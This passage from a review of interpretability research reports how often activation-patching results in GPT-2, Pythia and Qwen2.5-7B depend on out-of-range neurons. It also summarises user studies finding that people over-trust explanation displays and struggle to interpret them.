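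When the check was applied to unaltered models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30 per cent on one grammar task, but only for a method that searches for a direction that changes the answer, and that was barred from using the most obvious directions. An ordinary patch between two similar prompts is therefore less suspect than an intervention that a program has optimised to succeed.

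The library *reward-lens* (2026) automatically flags a patched activation that lies far from its component's normal distribution, and labels it harmful if it also has a large effect. A flag is a good reason to repeat the test with a smaller change, but Liu and Chen's results suggest that the lack of a flag offers little reassurance.

### Whether the displays help people

The best-known user study suggests that people trust such displays too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a dataset, then gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from it, with charts of how inputs such as age and education affect its predictions. Four of the 11 noticed that many missing ages had been replaced with the average, and only one noticed three different names for the same type of employer. In a survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately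 describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even when the explanations were deliberate nonsense, though more experienced people were less inclined to.

The 11 data scientists all had charts, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer faults without them. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) compared people who saw visual explanations with people who didn't. The 150 online workers had to guess which wrong label a model had given, and those who saw the explanations were about 10 per cent less accurate. Another kind of explanation helped in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), where people judged more accurately whether a prediction was right when they saw similar cases chosen by a new method than when they saw a different type of explanation.

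None of these studies covered neurons, heads or learned features, and Lincroft and colleagues write that almost all the evidence on how people read such explanations comes from other kinds of tool. Their workshop with philosophy students gives some evidence on the logit lens. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for stereotypes, and "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers. Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to design experiments that would show whether it was general. Some students became more confident in explaining how a model produces text, while those who had been the most confident at the start became less so.

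Users liked a tool for exploring learned features in text classifiers, but its short extracts sometimes gave them too little context to understand a feature, or to tell whether the model or the dataset label was wrong (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

Whether people like a tool is a poor measure of whether it helps them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, find the cause of an error and suggest a fix, then comparing their results with those of people who had no explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues made this kind of comparison in an experiment with partly covered photographs, and people who saw synthetic images did only modestly better than those who had no explanation.
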